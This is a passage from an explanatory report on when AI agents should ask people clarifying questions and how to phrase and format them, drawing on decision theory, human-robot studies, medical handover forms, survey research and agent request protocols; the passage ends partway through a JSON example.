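The most informative comparison varied the penalty for each question, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical games. At penalties from 0.01 to 0.05, the value-of-information method beat the best of the simpler rules by 0.34 to 1.36 points, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned those rules separately for each penalty. At 0.10, it scored 0.90 points lower than the best simpler rule. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored zero. So when the penalty was high, the agent overestimated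 the value of its questions. One likely reason is that it always picks the question with the highest estimated value, and the highest of several rough estimates tends to be too high.

Poor calibration can also make a model underestimate the value of asking a question. If a mistake wastes four hours, a model that is 98.5% confident but right only 83% of the time, like the one in Sánchez's tests, will estimate that a perfect answer would save less than four minutes on average. The true figure is about 41 minutes.

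*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) directly compared value of information with information gain as ways to choose questions. Its method, REVOIR, has a model propose five things the user might mean, then estimates how good its reply would be with and without a clarifying answer. When simulated users asked GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous factual questions, choosing clarifying questions by information gain, or asking until entropy was low enough, gave about the same accuracy as REVOIR but took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. One intuitive reason is that learning which of two things a user meant always reduces entropy, even when one reply would have worked for both.

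REVOIR also accounts for the user's ability to correct a mistake. If corrections take little effort, showing a first attempt may be as informative as asking. In a test with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it, while every other method needed more. For the checkout, the agent could build a test page that charges $80 and let the developer object, but this would not be sensible on the live site.

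An agent that calls software tools can take its list of possibilities from the tools, since each tool specifies which inputs it accepts. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to call "Alex from work". Two contacts are called Alex, but only one has a work number, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. The user also wants to text Maya, who has two numbers, so the assistant should ask which to use instead of assuming the default.

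One method gives every permitted value of a missing input the same probability. If a flight could be on either of two dates and in any of three cabin classes, each of the six possible bookings has a probability of 1/6. Learning the date would give the agent's best guess a 1/3 chance of being right, while learning the cabin would give it a 1/2 chance, so the agent asks about the cabin first. The method also applies a penalty that grows each time the agent returns to an input it has already asked about.

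Suri and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, the agent asked 1.39 questions per task, compared with 2.07 to 3.42 for four other methods, and made 60% of the required tool calls correctly, compared with 43% to 56%. Raising the penalty from zero to its normal setting removed 18% to 27% of the questions with almost no effect on accuracy, so those questions had been redundant. The agent still asked roughly one question per task when the request already contained everything it needed. The method also treats every wrong call as equally bad, so it would rank a question about the cabin above one about the date even if the wrong date meant a missed wedding.

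Deng and colleagues instead train a small model to ask good questions, so that it doesn't have to calculate their value each time. The training program has access to the simulated user's goal, and it rewards the model for how much each question and answer raise the probability the model gives to that goal. Doubling the probability is worth one bit, which is divided by the length of the goal so that long goals don't count for more. Not asking scores zero, and a pointless question can score below zero. The simulated user reveals details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, the model could have earned rewards by asking something generic.

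Deng and colleagues then added the trained model to five different agents handling retail and airline customer service. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. A larger model without the training asked more than twice as many questions and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. The choice of reward seems to have been important. With one of the agents, success was 15.4% without questions and 17.8% with the trained model. When the reward was instead based on another language model's rating of the questions, success fell to 13.2%, worse than never asking. A question can evidently look good to a judge and still yield no useful information. The airline test had only 50 tasks, though, so a gap of two or three points there is one or two tasks.

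### What coding requests leave out

Another way to find valuable questions is to remove a piece of information from a task and count how many more attempts fail. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) did this with 381 programming tasks. They split each task description into parts, such as the observed failure, the desired behavior and the steps to reproduce the problem, and tested four models on versions with different parts missing.

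For bug fixes, knowing the desired behavior made by far the biggest difference. Without it, the share of bugs the models fixed fell by 8.0 percentage points on average, and by at least 7.1 points for every model. Removing the reproduction steps, software environment details and any other background together lowered it by only 1.8 points. For new features, the most useful addition was the user's reason for wanting the feature. Removing it lowered the success rate by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was statistically clear for only one of the four models. Kim and colleagues suggest that a feature request already describes the desired behavior, which leaves less for the user to add.

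People seldom tell an AI system what behavior they want or why they want it. Of 718 opening requests that developers sent to coding agents, Kim and colleagues found that 88% stated only the problem, alone or with a little extra information such as a link or a date. Only about 5% gave the desired behavior or the motivation.

If a developer reports that the order page shows the wrong total for a customer with two discounts, the agent should first ask what the total ought to be. Bug-report forms often ask for the software version or the steps to reproduce the fault, but these questions are probably less useful because the agent can often find the answers itself. It can run the page and see $72, but the code may not show that the shop wanted $80. Kim and colleagues' figures are averages, and they may not hold for a fault that appears only on one kind of phone. The study also put the information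 in the description from the start, so it did not measure how much of the benefit an agent would recover by asking for it. It did not test the strongest models.

### Possibilities missing from the list

All the methods that estimate value while the agent works begin with a list of possibilities, and they can't estimate the value of asking about anything that isn't on it. Suppose the shop plans to replace its loyalty discount with a points scheme next week, but the checkout agent's list contains only "the discounts stack" and "they don't". The agent would calculate that asking about the loyalty discount's future has no value, because neither possibility depends on the answer. More evidence won't help, since Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

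The lists have different sources, but all have this gap. Dong and colleagues supply the possible actions and questions in advance. REVOIR's model generates its own five interpretations and can revise them after each reply, but it may keep missing the same one. A tool's specification covers every input the tool accepts, but not the possibility that the user needs a different tool. Even the method of Deng and colleagues, which uses the true goal during training, can't provide it to the agent once the agent is in use.

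An agent can set aside some probability for "none of these", as KnowNo does with its unlisted option. This may be enough to make the agent ask, but the agent still can't estimate the question's value, because it doesn't know what it would do differently or how much harm a mistake would do. A low calculated value is therefore weak evidence that nothing needs asking, particularly on an unfamiliar task where the agent found only two or three possibilities.

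The reviewer can supply information the agent lacks, but only after receiving a message. A developer who reads "$72, $80 or something else?" can reply that the loyalty discount ends on Friday. If the agent is 99% sure of $80 and sends nothing, nothing prompts the developer to mention the discount's end date.

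## Giving the reviewer the facts needed to answer

By the time the checkout agent asks about discounts, it has read the specification, run the tests and searched the issue history. The developer may have seen none of this, or may have seen it a month ago. They may therefore lack what psychologists call common ground, which is what two people both know and know that they share. A request has to include enough context to fill that gap but be short enough that the reviewer can still find the question.

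### Common ground

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a Collaborative Process*, measured how much common ground shortens a message. In each of six rounds, one person described 12 abstract figures so that a partner, who could not see the speaker's set, could put a matching set in the same order. Speakers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. One figure was first described at length as somebody ice skating with both arms stretched forward, and was eventually called "the ice skater". That label is enough for the partner but almost useless to someone who joins in round six.

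After three hours and five rounds of work on a checkout, an agent's notes are full of names it made up along the way, such as "the stacking case" or "plan B". These names easily end up in a message to a reviewer who missed the earlier rounds, so the agent should remove them first.

Sending the whole transcript doesn't solve the problem. In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, Schober and Clark (1989) had other people listen in on conversations of this kind. Even listeners who heard every word from the beginning identified fewer figures correctly than the speaker's partner, because the partner could stop the speaker and check. Like those listeners, a developer reading an agent's log can't interrupt to check, and the log is much longer than those conversations.

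Robotics researchers took up the idea early. In *Phrasing Questions*, Kruijff and Brenner (2009) argued that a robot's question has to show what it is about and what kind of answer it calls for, relative to the common ground between robot and human. They saw phrasing a question as more than filling an empty slot. The checkout agent has an empty slot, perhaps a setting in the code called "discount_mode", but a developer asked "What should discount_mode be?" has to find out what the setting does before answering.

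This additional context can bury the question, so it helps to put the question first. In *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding*, Bransford and Johnson (1972) read people a deliberately obscure passage about a procedure that involved sorting things into piles. The topic was washing clothes. People who learned the topic beforehand recalled an average of 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas. Those who learned it only afterwards recalled 2.7, no better than those who never learned it (2.8). The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary message, which is less obscure, but a developer who reads three paragraphs about coupons before reaching the question may still have to read them again.

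### What machines should include when they ask

A few experiments varied what a machine tells people when it asks them a question, then checked whether their answers were right. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) was the first of these and used robots.

Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, then turned to software that asks people to classify data. They identified the five most common features of requests in earlier systems of this kind: the machine's uncertainty, the amount of context, how detailed that context was, the machine's predicted answer, and a request for user feedback. In one study, people labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In the other, they sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were at work.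 The researchers scored these answers against the strangers' own reports.

In both studies, people answered most accurately when the machine gave them enough context and its own prediction but left out how uncertain it was. However, a wrong prediction can also lead people towards a wrong answer. Some of the prediction's benefit may have come from showing people what kind of answer was needed, which is Kruijff and Brenner's second requirement. If so, a list of answer options might provide the same benefit without favoring one of them, but these studies did not separate the effect of showing the kind of answer needed from the effect of suggesting a particular answer.

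Context helped people label even their own activities, which is more surprising because they had been there and in principle knew more than the sensors did. But they didn't know which moment the question was about. A developer who wrote half the checkout may need the same kind of help.

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey studied robots again in 2012, this time with bystanders rather than trained supervisors answering the questions. According to *Ask The Right Question* (2012), a summary of the work, 48 Pittsburgh residents took part. In one task, people built structures from children's blocks while a toy robot watched and asked for help identifying the pieces. In the other, a larger robot led people through a building and asked for help finding a room. A hidden experimenter controlled the robots. The participants were under time pressure and could ignore the questions, as real bystanders can.

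The robots' questions varied in whether they described the surroundings, gave the robot's best guess, expressed uncertainty about it, and asked for feedback about the sensors behind the guess. One combination produced the most accurate answers in both tasks. It also beat the combination that experts in human-robot interaction had predicted would work best, so even an expert's intuition may be a poor guide to what a request form should include.

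The two lines of work differ somewhat on whether mentioning uncertainty helps. In the 2010 studies, leaving it out gave the best labels. *Ask The Right Question* reports that people took more care over their answers when the robot expressed uncertainty, even though they didn't seem to notice that it was uncertain. This may be because a bystander in a hurry needs a reason to make an effort, while a person who has agreed to label data has already decided to make one. In all these experiments, uncertainty meant doubt about the machine's guess. None of them tested the fuller statement recommended earlier for the checkout, which identifies the two conflicting documents for the developer.

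Other robot studies also support giving context and being precise. The 2018 review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a system by Knepper and colleagues that words requests for help when a robot gets stuck. The system chose the wording that left the least doubt about what help was needed. For example, a robot assembling furniture could ask for the white table leg on the black table instead of just calling for help. People preferred these requests to general ones and helped faster and more accurately.

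In a 2026 study, *Context-Awareness and Biologically Inspired Behaviour Based on Attention Mechanisms*, people watched videos of two robots making requests. They often described the robot that did not refer to its surroundings as vague, and were less clear about how to give it what it needed. But the other robot also pointed, looked at things and was more polite, and the study recorded people's impressions rather than their answers to the requests, so it adds only a little to the case for including context.

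Much of the newer research can't show what a question should contain, because no human answers the questions. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a script plays the human, and it is right 80% of the time however the robot words its question. This setup can show when asking is worthwhile, but a robot that supplies every relevant fact gets no better answers than one that supplies none. Language models that play users in tests of software agents usually have the task in front of them, so they never have to work out, as a human reviewer might, what a message refers to after an hour spent on something else.

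### What medicine has learned about briefing people

Hospitals have tested structured messages on a far larger scale, using outcomes that matter more than preference ratings. A nurse who phones a doctor at three in the morning is in much the same position as an agent that can't continue without human input. The nurse has been watching the patient for hours and needs a decision from a doctor who was asleep.

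SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is a fixed format for a nurse's call to a doctor. The nurse might report that a patient's blood pressure has fallen to 80 over 50 (situation), that the patient had abdominal surgery yesterday (background), that the cause may be internal bleeding (assessment), and that the doctor should come now (recommendation). The problem comes first, so the doctor already knows why the background matters when the nurse gives it.

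Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the Communication and Patient Hand-Off Tool SBAR on Patient Safety*, reviewed 11 studies of SBAR. Eight compared the same hospitals or wards before and after they introduced it, and three had a control group. The studies measured 26 patient outcomes. Eight outcomes improved significantly, 11 improved but without a reported statistical test, six did not change significantly, and one got worse. Müller and colleagues call this moderate evidence, strongest for phone calls, and note the lack of high-quality research on this widely used tool.

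*SBAR Improves Nurse-Physician Communication and Reduces Unexpected Death* (De Meester et al., 2013) reports that after nurses at a Belgian hospital learned the SBAR form, unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while unplanned transfers to intensive care rose. Both changes would make sense if doctors were acting sooner on what nurses told them. But the study had no control group, and the rate of such rare deaths can vary a good deal by chance.

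The evidence is stronger for I-PASS, a form for handing over patients at shift changes. The form covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and a synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) followed 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after junior doctors began using I-PASS.

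| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm nobody could have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Unpreventable harm, which better briefing can't reduce, barely changed, as one would expect if the handovers caused the improvement. The length of the handovers also matters, because longer ones take more attention. Doctors passed on more of the key facts in practically the same time, so the form seems to have replaced less useful talk.

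The study can't show which part of the program reduced errors, because the hospitals also ran workshops, had senior doctors observe handovers and give feedback, and campaigned to change habits. A company that copies the five headings into a message template would be adopting only the easiest part of the program. When Starmer and colleagues analysed the nine hospitals separately, only six had a significant fall in errors.

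A smaller study shows why people need a form. In *Interns Overestimate the Effectiveness of Their Hand-off Communication*, Chang and colleagues (2010) interviewed junior pediatric doctors after they had handed over their patients. The most important point about a patient failed to get across 60% of the time, although the doctor going off duty believed it had. Tasks to do got across 65% of the time and advice on what to do if something happened 69% of the time, but plain facts only 38% of the time. If the same holds for written requests, an agent should attach each fact to the decision it affects. For example, an agent that reports "The tests cover each discount separately" should add "so they will pass whichever rule you choose." The developer then knows not to rely on the tests when choosing.

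It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI systems. Doctors and nurses share years of training, so they can convey a lot in a few words, whereas an agent often doesn't know what its reviewer knows. Medical briefings are also mostly spoken, so the doctor can interrupt the nurse with a question, and I-PASS requires repeating the main points. A written request that is read hours later has no such checks, so it has to give the right context the first time.

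Tired doctors typically leave things out. Language models do too, but they also write far more than anybody can read, as Anthropic's reading-time estimates suggest. A background heading on a form prompts a nurse to mention the surgery, but it could prompt an agent to add four paragraphs. The medical results support a fixed order and a fixed set of essentials, but an agent will also need a limit on length, which hospitals had less reason to test.

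### What guides for builders recommend

Advice for people who build agents is mostly consistent about what a request should contain. *12-Factor Agents* (Horthy, 2025), a widely read set of design principles, treats contacting a human as one more tool the agent can call, with separate fields for the question, the context, the urgency and the format of the answer. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, added requests for user input in June 2025. Each request consists of a message and a description of the form the answer must take. The CHAP draft standard adds the reason for the referral.

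These formats don't specify what belongs in the context field, so it could hold the one decisive fact or a summary of everything the agent did. Jarmak goes further, arguing that provenance, the record of where each piece of evidence came from, should appear where people review the work, and that agents should accept only evidence tied to the current state of the code. Jarmak catalogs 206 records on reliability, 13 of which are research leads rather than established practices, and cautions that the strength of the evidence varies by topic.

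Some indirect evidence also supports telling reviewers what is at stake. Rashid and colleagues (2006) told some users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, how much their ratings would help other people. Those users rated more films than users who weren't told, and the effect was larger when the beneficiaries shared the user's tastes. Similarly, the Pittsburgh experiments suggested that people put little effort into questions that seem irrelevant to them.

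Put together, the support for each recommended item looks like this:

| Item | Support | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding context | Tested by Rosenthal and Dey | Accuracy of answers |
| The exact help required | Tested by Knepper and colleagues | Speed and accuracy of help |
| A fixed order of contents | Tested in hospitals, together with training | Errors and harm to patients |
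| What is at stake | Tested by Rashid and colleagues | Willingness to contribute, not accuracy |
| What the system has already tried | Advice | |
| The source of each fact | Advice | |

The bottom two items may well be as useful as the others, since reporting a failed search saves the reviewer from repeating it and giving a source lets the reviewer check a fact in seconds. But these arguments rest on common sense, which in the Pittsburgh experiments was a poor guide to what a request should contain.

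### Choosing the facts

The earlier test for questions, whether the answer could change a decision, also applies to facts. A fact belongs in a request if a reviewer who didn't know it might answer differently or be unable to answer at all. The agent can leave out which rounding library it chose, even if choosing took a long time. It should mention that the checkout goes live on Thursday, because a developer who would guess three days before launch might call marketing the day before.

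A summary of what the agent tried usually belongs in the request. The developer doesn't need a list of 40 files, but if a search found nothing, the request should give the search terms, because "nothing in the issue history" means little without them. If the agent searched for "stacking" and the shop's staff always write "combining offers", the developer will spot the problem at once. Naming the places the agent couldn't look is equally useful.

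The agent should cite the specific section or line that supports each finding, not just name a 60-page document. It should link to the version it read, since somebody may have edited the page afterward. It should also distinguish what it read from what it inferred. For example, "The specification has no rule for both discounts" reports what the agent read, while "The shop probably doesn't allow both" is an inference. A developer who mistakes that inference for a line in the specification is likely to approve it without checking.

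The request leaves out the transcript but links to the relevant step for anyone who needs it. The link works only if the transcript is preserved. Jarmak recommends keeping an original record that nothing can alter and building summaries from it, each item marked with its origin. Many agents overwrite their notes as they condense them to save space, which may leave nothing to link to when the developer asks where a claim came from.

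The agent can also influence the answer by choosing which facts to include. An agent that expects $80 to be right could mention every fact in favor of a single discount and leave out the test that requires both. Every sentence would be true, but the developer would be reading a recommendation presented as background. So the request should always include the strongest fact against the answer the agent expects, even if that makes it a line longer.

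For the original checkout question, where the specification has a gap rather than a conflict, the context might then read as follows, placed directly after the question and with each section number linked:

> The specification gives $20 off for a coupon (section 4.2) and 10% off for loyalty members (section 4.3). Neither section covers an order with both. The agent searched the issue history for "coupon", "loyalty", "stack" and "combine" and found no decision, and it has no access to marketing's documents. About one customer in eight holds both discounts, so the wrong rule would misprice their orders from Thursday's launch. The tests will pass under any of the rules below. The full log is linked here.

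This takes well under a minute to read. The two section numbers let the developer check the supposed gap. The search terms show what the agent might have missed, and the sentence about marketing suggests where the answer may be. One customer in eight is enough to justify a phone call, though one in a thousand might not be.

The right facts also depend on who reads them. If the developer forwards the request to marketing, the line about the tests won't help, and the section numbers may refer to a document that nobody in marketing can open. Marketing will still understand the prices and the launch date. An agent that knows its request may be forwarded should therefore start with the facts anyone at the shop would understand and end with the technical ones, where the developer can delete them before forwarding it.

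## Wording the question and offering answers

A developer who knows everything relevant about the coupons can still misread an agent's question, such as "Which discount should apply first?" A developer who assumes that both discounts apply will think the agent is asking about the order of the deductions. One who assumes that each purchase gets only one discount will think the agent is asking which discount to use. Both might answer "the coupon", but the first would mean $72 and the second $80. The agent has to check whether its question could be read in other ways, because checking only that it fits the intended meaning won't reveal the ambiguity.

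### Choosing words a listener will understand

Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, built this check into the furniture-assembling robots mentioned earlier. The robots put together a small IKEA table in 48 steps. This took about ten minutes without failures, but a failure occurred roughly every two minutes. Before and after each step, the program compared the state it expected with measurements from a motion-tracking system. If a robot should have been holding a table leg and wasn't, the program identified what a person could do to fix the problem, such as handing over one particular white leg, and then had to put that action into words.

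The candidate sentences came from a small grammar of verbs, objects and prepositions. The program scored them with a model of word meanings trained on requests that people had written for videos of furniture assembly. The model estimated how well each phrase fitted an object or action in the room, then multiplied the estimates to get the fit of the whole sentence.

The simpler of two scoring rules picks the sentence that best fits the intended action. It favors short sentences because each extra phrase multiplies the fit by a number no greater than 1. "The white leg" therefore always scores at least as well as "the white leg that is on the black table", even if the room contains several white legs.

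The better rule divides that fit by the sentence's total fit with everything the person might do:

score = fit(sentence, intended action) / Σ fit(sentence, action)

The sum covers all possible actions, including the intended one. This is Bayes' rule with every action equally likely before the person hears the sentence, so the score is the probability that a listener who understands words as the model does will choose the right action. With invented numbers for a room with three legs, it works like this:

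| Leg the person might hand over | Fit with "the white leg" | Fit with "the white leg that is on the black table" |
|---|---|---|
| White, on the black table (intended) | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| White, on the floor | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Black, on the floor | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Score | 0.90 / 1.85 = 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.76 = 0.95 |

The longer sentence fits the intended leg slightly less well, but it hardly fits the other legs at all. Calculating the sum is slow because the program has to interpret each sentence in every possible way, so it applies the better rule only to the sentences that scored best under the simpler one.

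Tellex and colleagues first tested the wording online. Workers looked at a picture of a scene, read the robot's request, and chose which of five videos showed the right response, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

| How the request was worded | Example | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Help me" | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Sentence fitted to the scene | "Give me the white leg" | 52.3% |
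| Listener model | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 64.3% |
| Written by hand | "Take the table leg that is on the table", plus an instruction to give it to the robot | 94% |

The template and the sentence fitted to the scene did not differ significantly, but the listener model's improvement was statistically significant. It still fell 30 percentage points short of the sentences the researchers wrote themselves. Most of its failures came from remaining ambiguity. For example, many people confused the leg "near" the black table with the leg "under" it, and the grammar had no "next to" to distinguish them. The researchers had also refined their own sentences by testing them on online workers, which shows how people will read a sentence more directly than any model of a listener does.

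In the second experiment, 16 people worked on their own assembly task while the robots built furniture nearby and called for help. Eight heard only "Please help me", and the other eight heard sentences from the listener model. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* reports that the share of interventions without an error was 57.1% with the vague request and 77.6% with the model's sentences (p = 0.039). The average intervention also fell from 33.3 seconds to 25.1, excluding those in which people had to hand a part to a robot, which they found difficult even after practice, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.092). The share of problems solved within the one-minute limit rose from 70.3% to 80%, which was not significant either (p = 0.174), perhaps because people who got a vague request had time to try several things. The evidence that specific wording makes people more accurate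 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them faster. Some participants also replied with questions, which the robots could not answer.

Current language models don't need a fixed grammar, but an agent can still use the same division. It could list the readings of its question that would lead to different code, give the draft to a separate model that has not seen the transcript, and score the draft by how often that model picks the intended reading. "Which discount should apply first?" might score about 0.5, while "What should a customer with both discounts pay for a $100 basket?" should score close to 1. The score is reliable only if the second model reads the question as a developer would, and one language model may find another's phrasing clearer than a developer does.

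### What survey research says about wording

Even a question that everyone reads the same way can push people towards an answer. Survey researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with questions about opinions. Their findings apply best to preferences and to reviewers who are partly guessing, because a developer who knows the discount rule will be harder to sway than a member of the public with no firm view.

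The simplest mistake is the double-barrelled question, which covers two matters but allows only one answer. If the agent asks, "Should the discounts stack and appear as separate lines on the receipt?", a "yes" settles both matters, but a "no" leaves three possibilities: stacking without separate lines, separate lines without stacking, or neither. The agent should ask about stacking first and may then not need the second question.

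A leading question builds a claim into its wording. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Estimates averaged about 41 miles per hour when the question used the verb "smashed into" and about 32 when it used "contacted". An agent that asks "How should I fix the test that wrongly expects $72?" assumes the test is wrong, and a developer in a hurry may explain how to change it without considering whether the specification is out of date.

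Yes/no questions subtly lead people, because many tend to agree with whatever statement they're given. The Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 55% of people in one of its polls agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. When interviewers offered a choice between military strength and diplomacy, only 33% chose strength. The second version names the alternative, so people don't have to think of it. For the same reason, "Should this basket cost $72 or $80?" is safer than "Should this basket cost $80?"

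The order of the options matters too. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, studied 118 races in Ohio, where the order of names varied between precincts. Order made a detectable difference in about half of them, and it nearly always helped the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. When people hear the options instead of reading them, the last one often has the advantage, which matters for robots and voice assistants. Pollsters can cancel the effect by shuffling the list for each person, but an agent usually asks one person once. It can at least use a neutral order, such as lowest price to highest, instead of putting its own expected answer first. Marking an option as recommended influences the choice more than order does, but it also gives the reviewer information.

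People tend to make up an answer when they have no way to say "I don't know". In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a law that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. A developer with only three prices to choose from may likewise pick one from a vague memory, and the agent will treat the guess as a decision.

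Krosnick and colleagues (2002) found in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* that a "don't know" option also attracts people who could answer but don't want to make the effort, and that offering it did not improve the remaining answers. An agent can reduce this risk by splitting "don't know" into replies that lead to different next steps. The agent can search elsewhere if the developer doesn't know, choose for itself if the developer has no preference, and ask who should make the decision if it belongs to marketing. Giving a name takes about as much effort as picking a price, so this last reply is a less attractive way to avoid thinking.

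### Yes/no, a list, a ranking or free text

The form of the answer limits how much the reviewer can tell the agent. For the $100 basket with three possible prices, the forms compare as follows:

| Form | Question | Most it can convey | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "Should it cost $80?" | 1 bit | "No" leaves two prices |
| Listed options | "Should it cost $70, $72 or $80?" | 1.6 bits | The right answer may be missing |
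| Ranking | "Rank these three prices." | 2.6 bits | It takes longer, and the agent may only need the first choice |
| Free text | "What should it cost?" | No fixed limit | The agent may misunderstand the reply |

A yes/no question works well for requesting permission for one exact action, where "no" is a complete answer because the agent then doesn't act. It also works when the agent has only two possibilities left and names both.

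Questions with listed options are quick to answer, and the answers are easy to act on, but the list narrows what people think of. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the question offered five issues, 58% chose the economy and 8% named something that wasn't listed. When there was no list, 35% said the economy and 43% named something other than those five issues. People could give an unlisted answer in both versions, so adding "something else" to a list doesn't fully make up for a missing option.

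Pollsters often put an open question to a small group first and build the list of answers from the replies. An agent can do something similar. If the task is unfamiliar and it has thought of only two possibilities, it should ask an open question. If several versions of the program produce $70, $72 and $80, it can offer those prices as a list. It can also combine the two approaches by asking, "What should this basket cost? The versions built so far give $70, $72 or $80, but the right price may be different."

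Asking people to rank options is seldom worthwhile. Krosnick's 1999 review *Survey Research* concluded that rankings are often more reliable than ratings, partly because people who rate items one at a time can give them all the same rating. But rankings take longer, and the extra information helps only if the first choice might be unavailable, as when an agent books a delivery slot that may already be taken. The checkout agent can implement any of the three prices, so it doesn't need the developer's second choice.

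If the reviewer can tick several options, an unticked box may mean "no" or "I didn't get that far". Smyth and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, found that people selected fewer items and spent less time on the question when they ticked all that applied than when they answered yes or no to each item. For the checkout, ticking both "coupon" and "loyalty discount" also wouldn't settle the price, because the total depends on which is applied first.

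In *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, Williams and Scheutz cite a 2015 experiment by Marge and Rudnicky in which people preferred robots to list options, even when another kind of question would have been more efficient. Williams and Scheutz suspected that this preference would not hold for long lists, so they asked 30 people to imagine telling a robot to pick up a mug from a table with several on it. With two mugs, 70% preferred "Would you like the red mug or the orange mug?" to "Which mug would you like?" With three mugs, only 20% preferred the list, and with six, 10% did. Williams and Scheutz therefore recommend listing options only when there are two.

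That advice fits the mug experiment better than the checkout question. The people giving the command could picture all the mugs and knew which one they wanted, so they learned nothing from the list, and the longest version repeated "or the" five times. The developer may not have thought about the order of the discounts, so the list of prices provides new information. Reading its three lines takes a few seconds. The experiment also recorded which question people liked but not which one led to the right mug.

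Another of its results, which carries over more easily, is that 80% of those asked preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?" The first wording shows that the robot has understood it should fetch something. An agent can likewise show that it has understood its task by asking what the basket should cost instead of what "discount" means in section 4.2.

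### How agent software encodes a request

Most agent software now has a fixed format for requests, and its fields determine which answers a reviewer can give. In the Model Context Protocol, the request comes from a server, a program that provides tools or data to an agent. The application the person is using, called the client, displays it. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes three main fields for a form:

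- `mode` is either "form" or "url". A server must use "url" for passwords, payment details and similar secrets, which sends the person to a separate web page so that the secret never passes through the model.
- `message` explains why the server needs the input.
- `requestedSchema` describes the answer. Each item in it can be text, a number, true/false or a choice from a list. Forms cannot contain other forms, which keeps them simple to display.

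The reply has an `action` field with one of three values. "Accept" means the person submitted an answer, "decline" that they refused, and "cancel" that they dismissed the form without choosing. An agent might ask again later after a cancellation, but should look for an alternative after a refusal. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard that adapts this design, requires agents to handle refusals, cancellations and failures by falling back safely, retrying or abandoning the operation.

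Coding agents have their own question tools. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes the one that Claude uses, AskUserQuestion. Each call contains one to four questions. A question has a `question` field for its text, a `header` of at most 12 characters, two to four `options`, and a `multiSelect` field that determines whether the person can pick more than one. Each option has a short `label` and a longer `description`. The application developer can add an "Other" choice that accepts free text. Tzolov's *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (2026) presents a version that works with models from several companies. Its descriptions explain the implications and trade-offs of each option. For the checkout, the agent would use the description to explain that the loyalty discount applies to the full $100 before the coupon comes off.

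The four-option limit can affect the question itself. *Structured Input Showdown*, a comparison of three coding tools, points out that an agent with more than four possibilities has to split them up. It might ask two questions in a row, or it might instead drop the options it considers least likely, which are also the ones the reviewer is least likely to think of unprompted.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar tool. In *Feat: request user input tool*, Shijie Rao limited each call to three questions and told the model to prefer one unless several independent decisions are blocking progress. In *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX*, Cunningham later added an answer for "other" or "none", better support for notes, and a confirmation step before submitting with unanswered questions. A note lets a developer choose $72 and add "but check with marketing".

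The CHAP draft standard has a separate message type, `whisper.ask`, for a short question in the middle of a task. Shahid and colleagues distinguish it from a review, because there is no finished work to judge, and from a chat, because the agent sets the possible answers and the deadline in advance. Its fields include `question`, `options`, `default_if_no_answer` and `deadline`. In one of their examples, a support agent is handling a message from a customer who has two orders and wants to cancel one, but hasn't said which. CHAP's designers list evaluation in real use as future work, so there is no evidence yet on whether these fields lead to better answers.

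| | Model Context Protocol | AskUserQuestion | CHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | `message` | `question` | `question` |
| Possible answers | `requestedSchema` | `options` | `options` |
| Free text | A text item in the form | "Other", if the application offers it | None in the published examples |
| What happens without an answer | No field | No field | `default_if_no_answer` |
| Time limit | No field | No field | `deadline` |

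A default, as the term is used here, determines what the system does if the person submits nothing. This is different from the Model Context Protocol's `default` field, which contains the value the form shows before the person has touched it. That pre-filled value affects what people submit.

As a Model Context Protocol form, the checkout question could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
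  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
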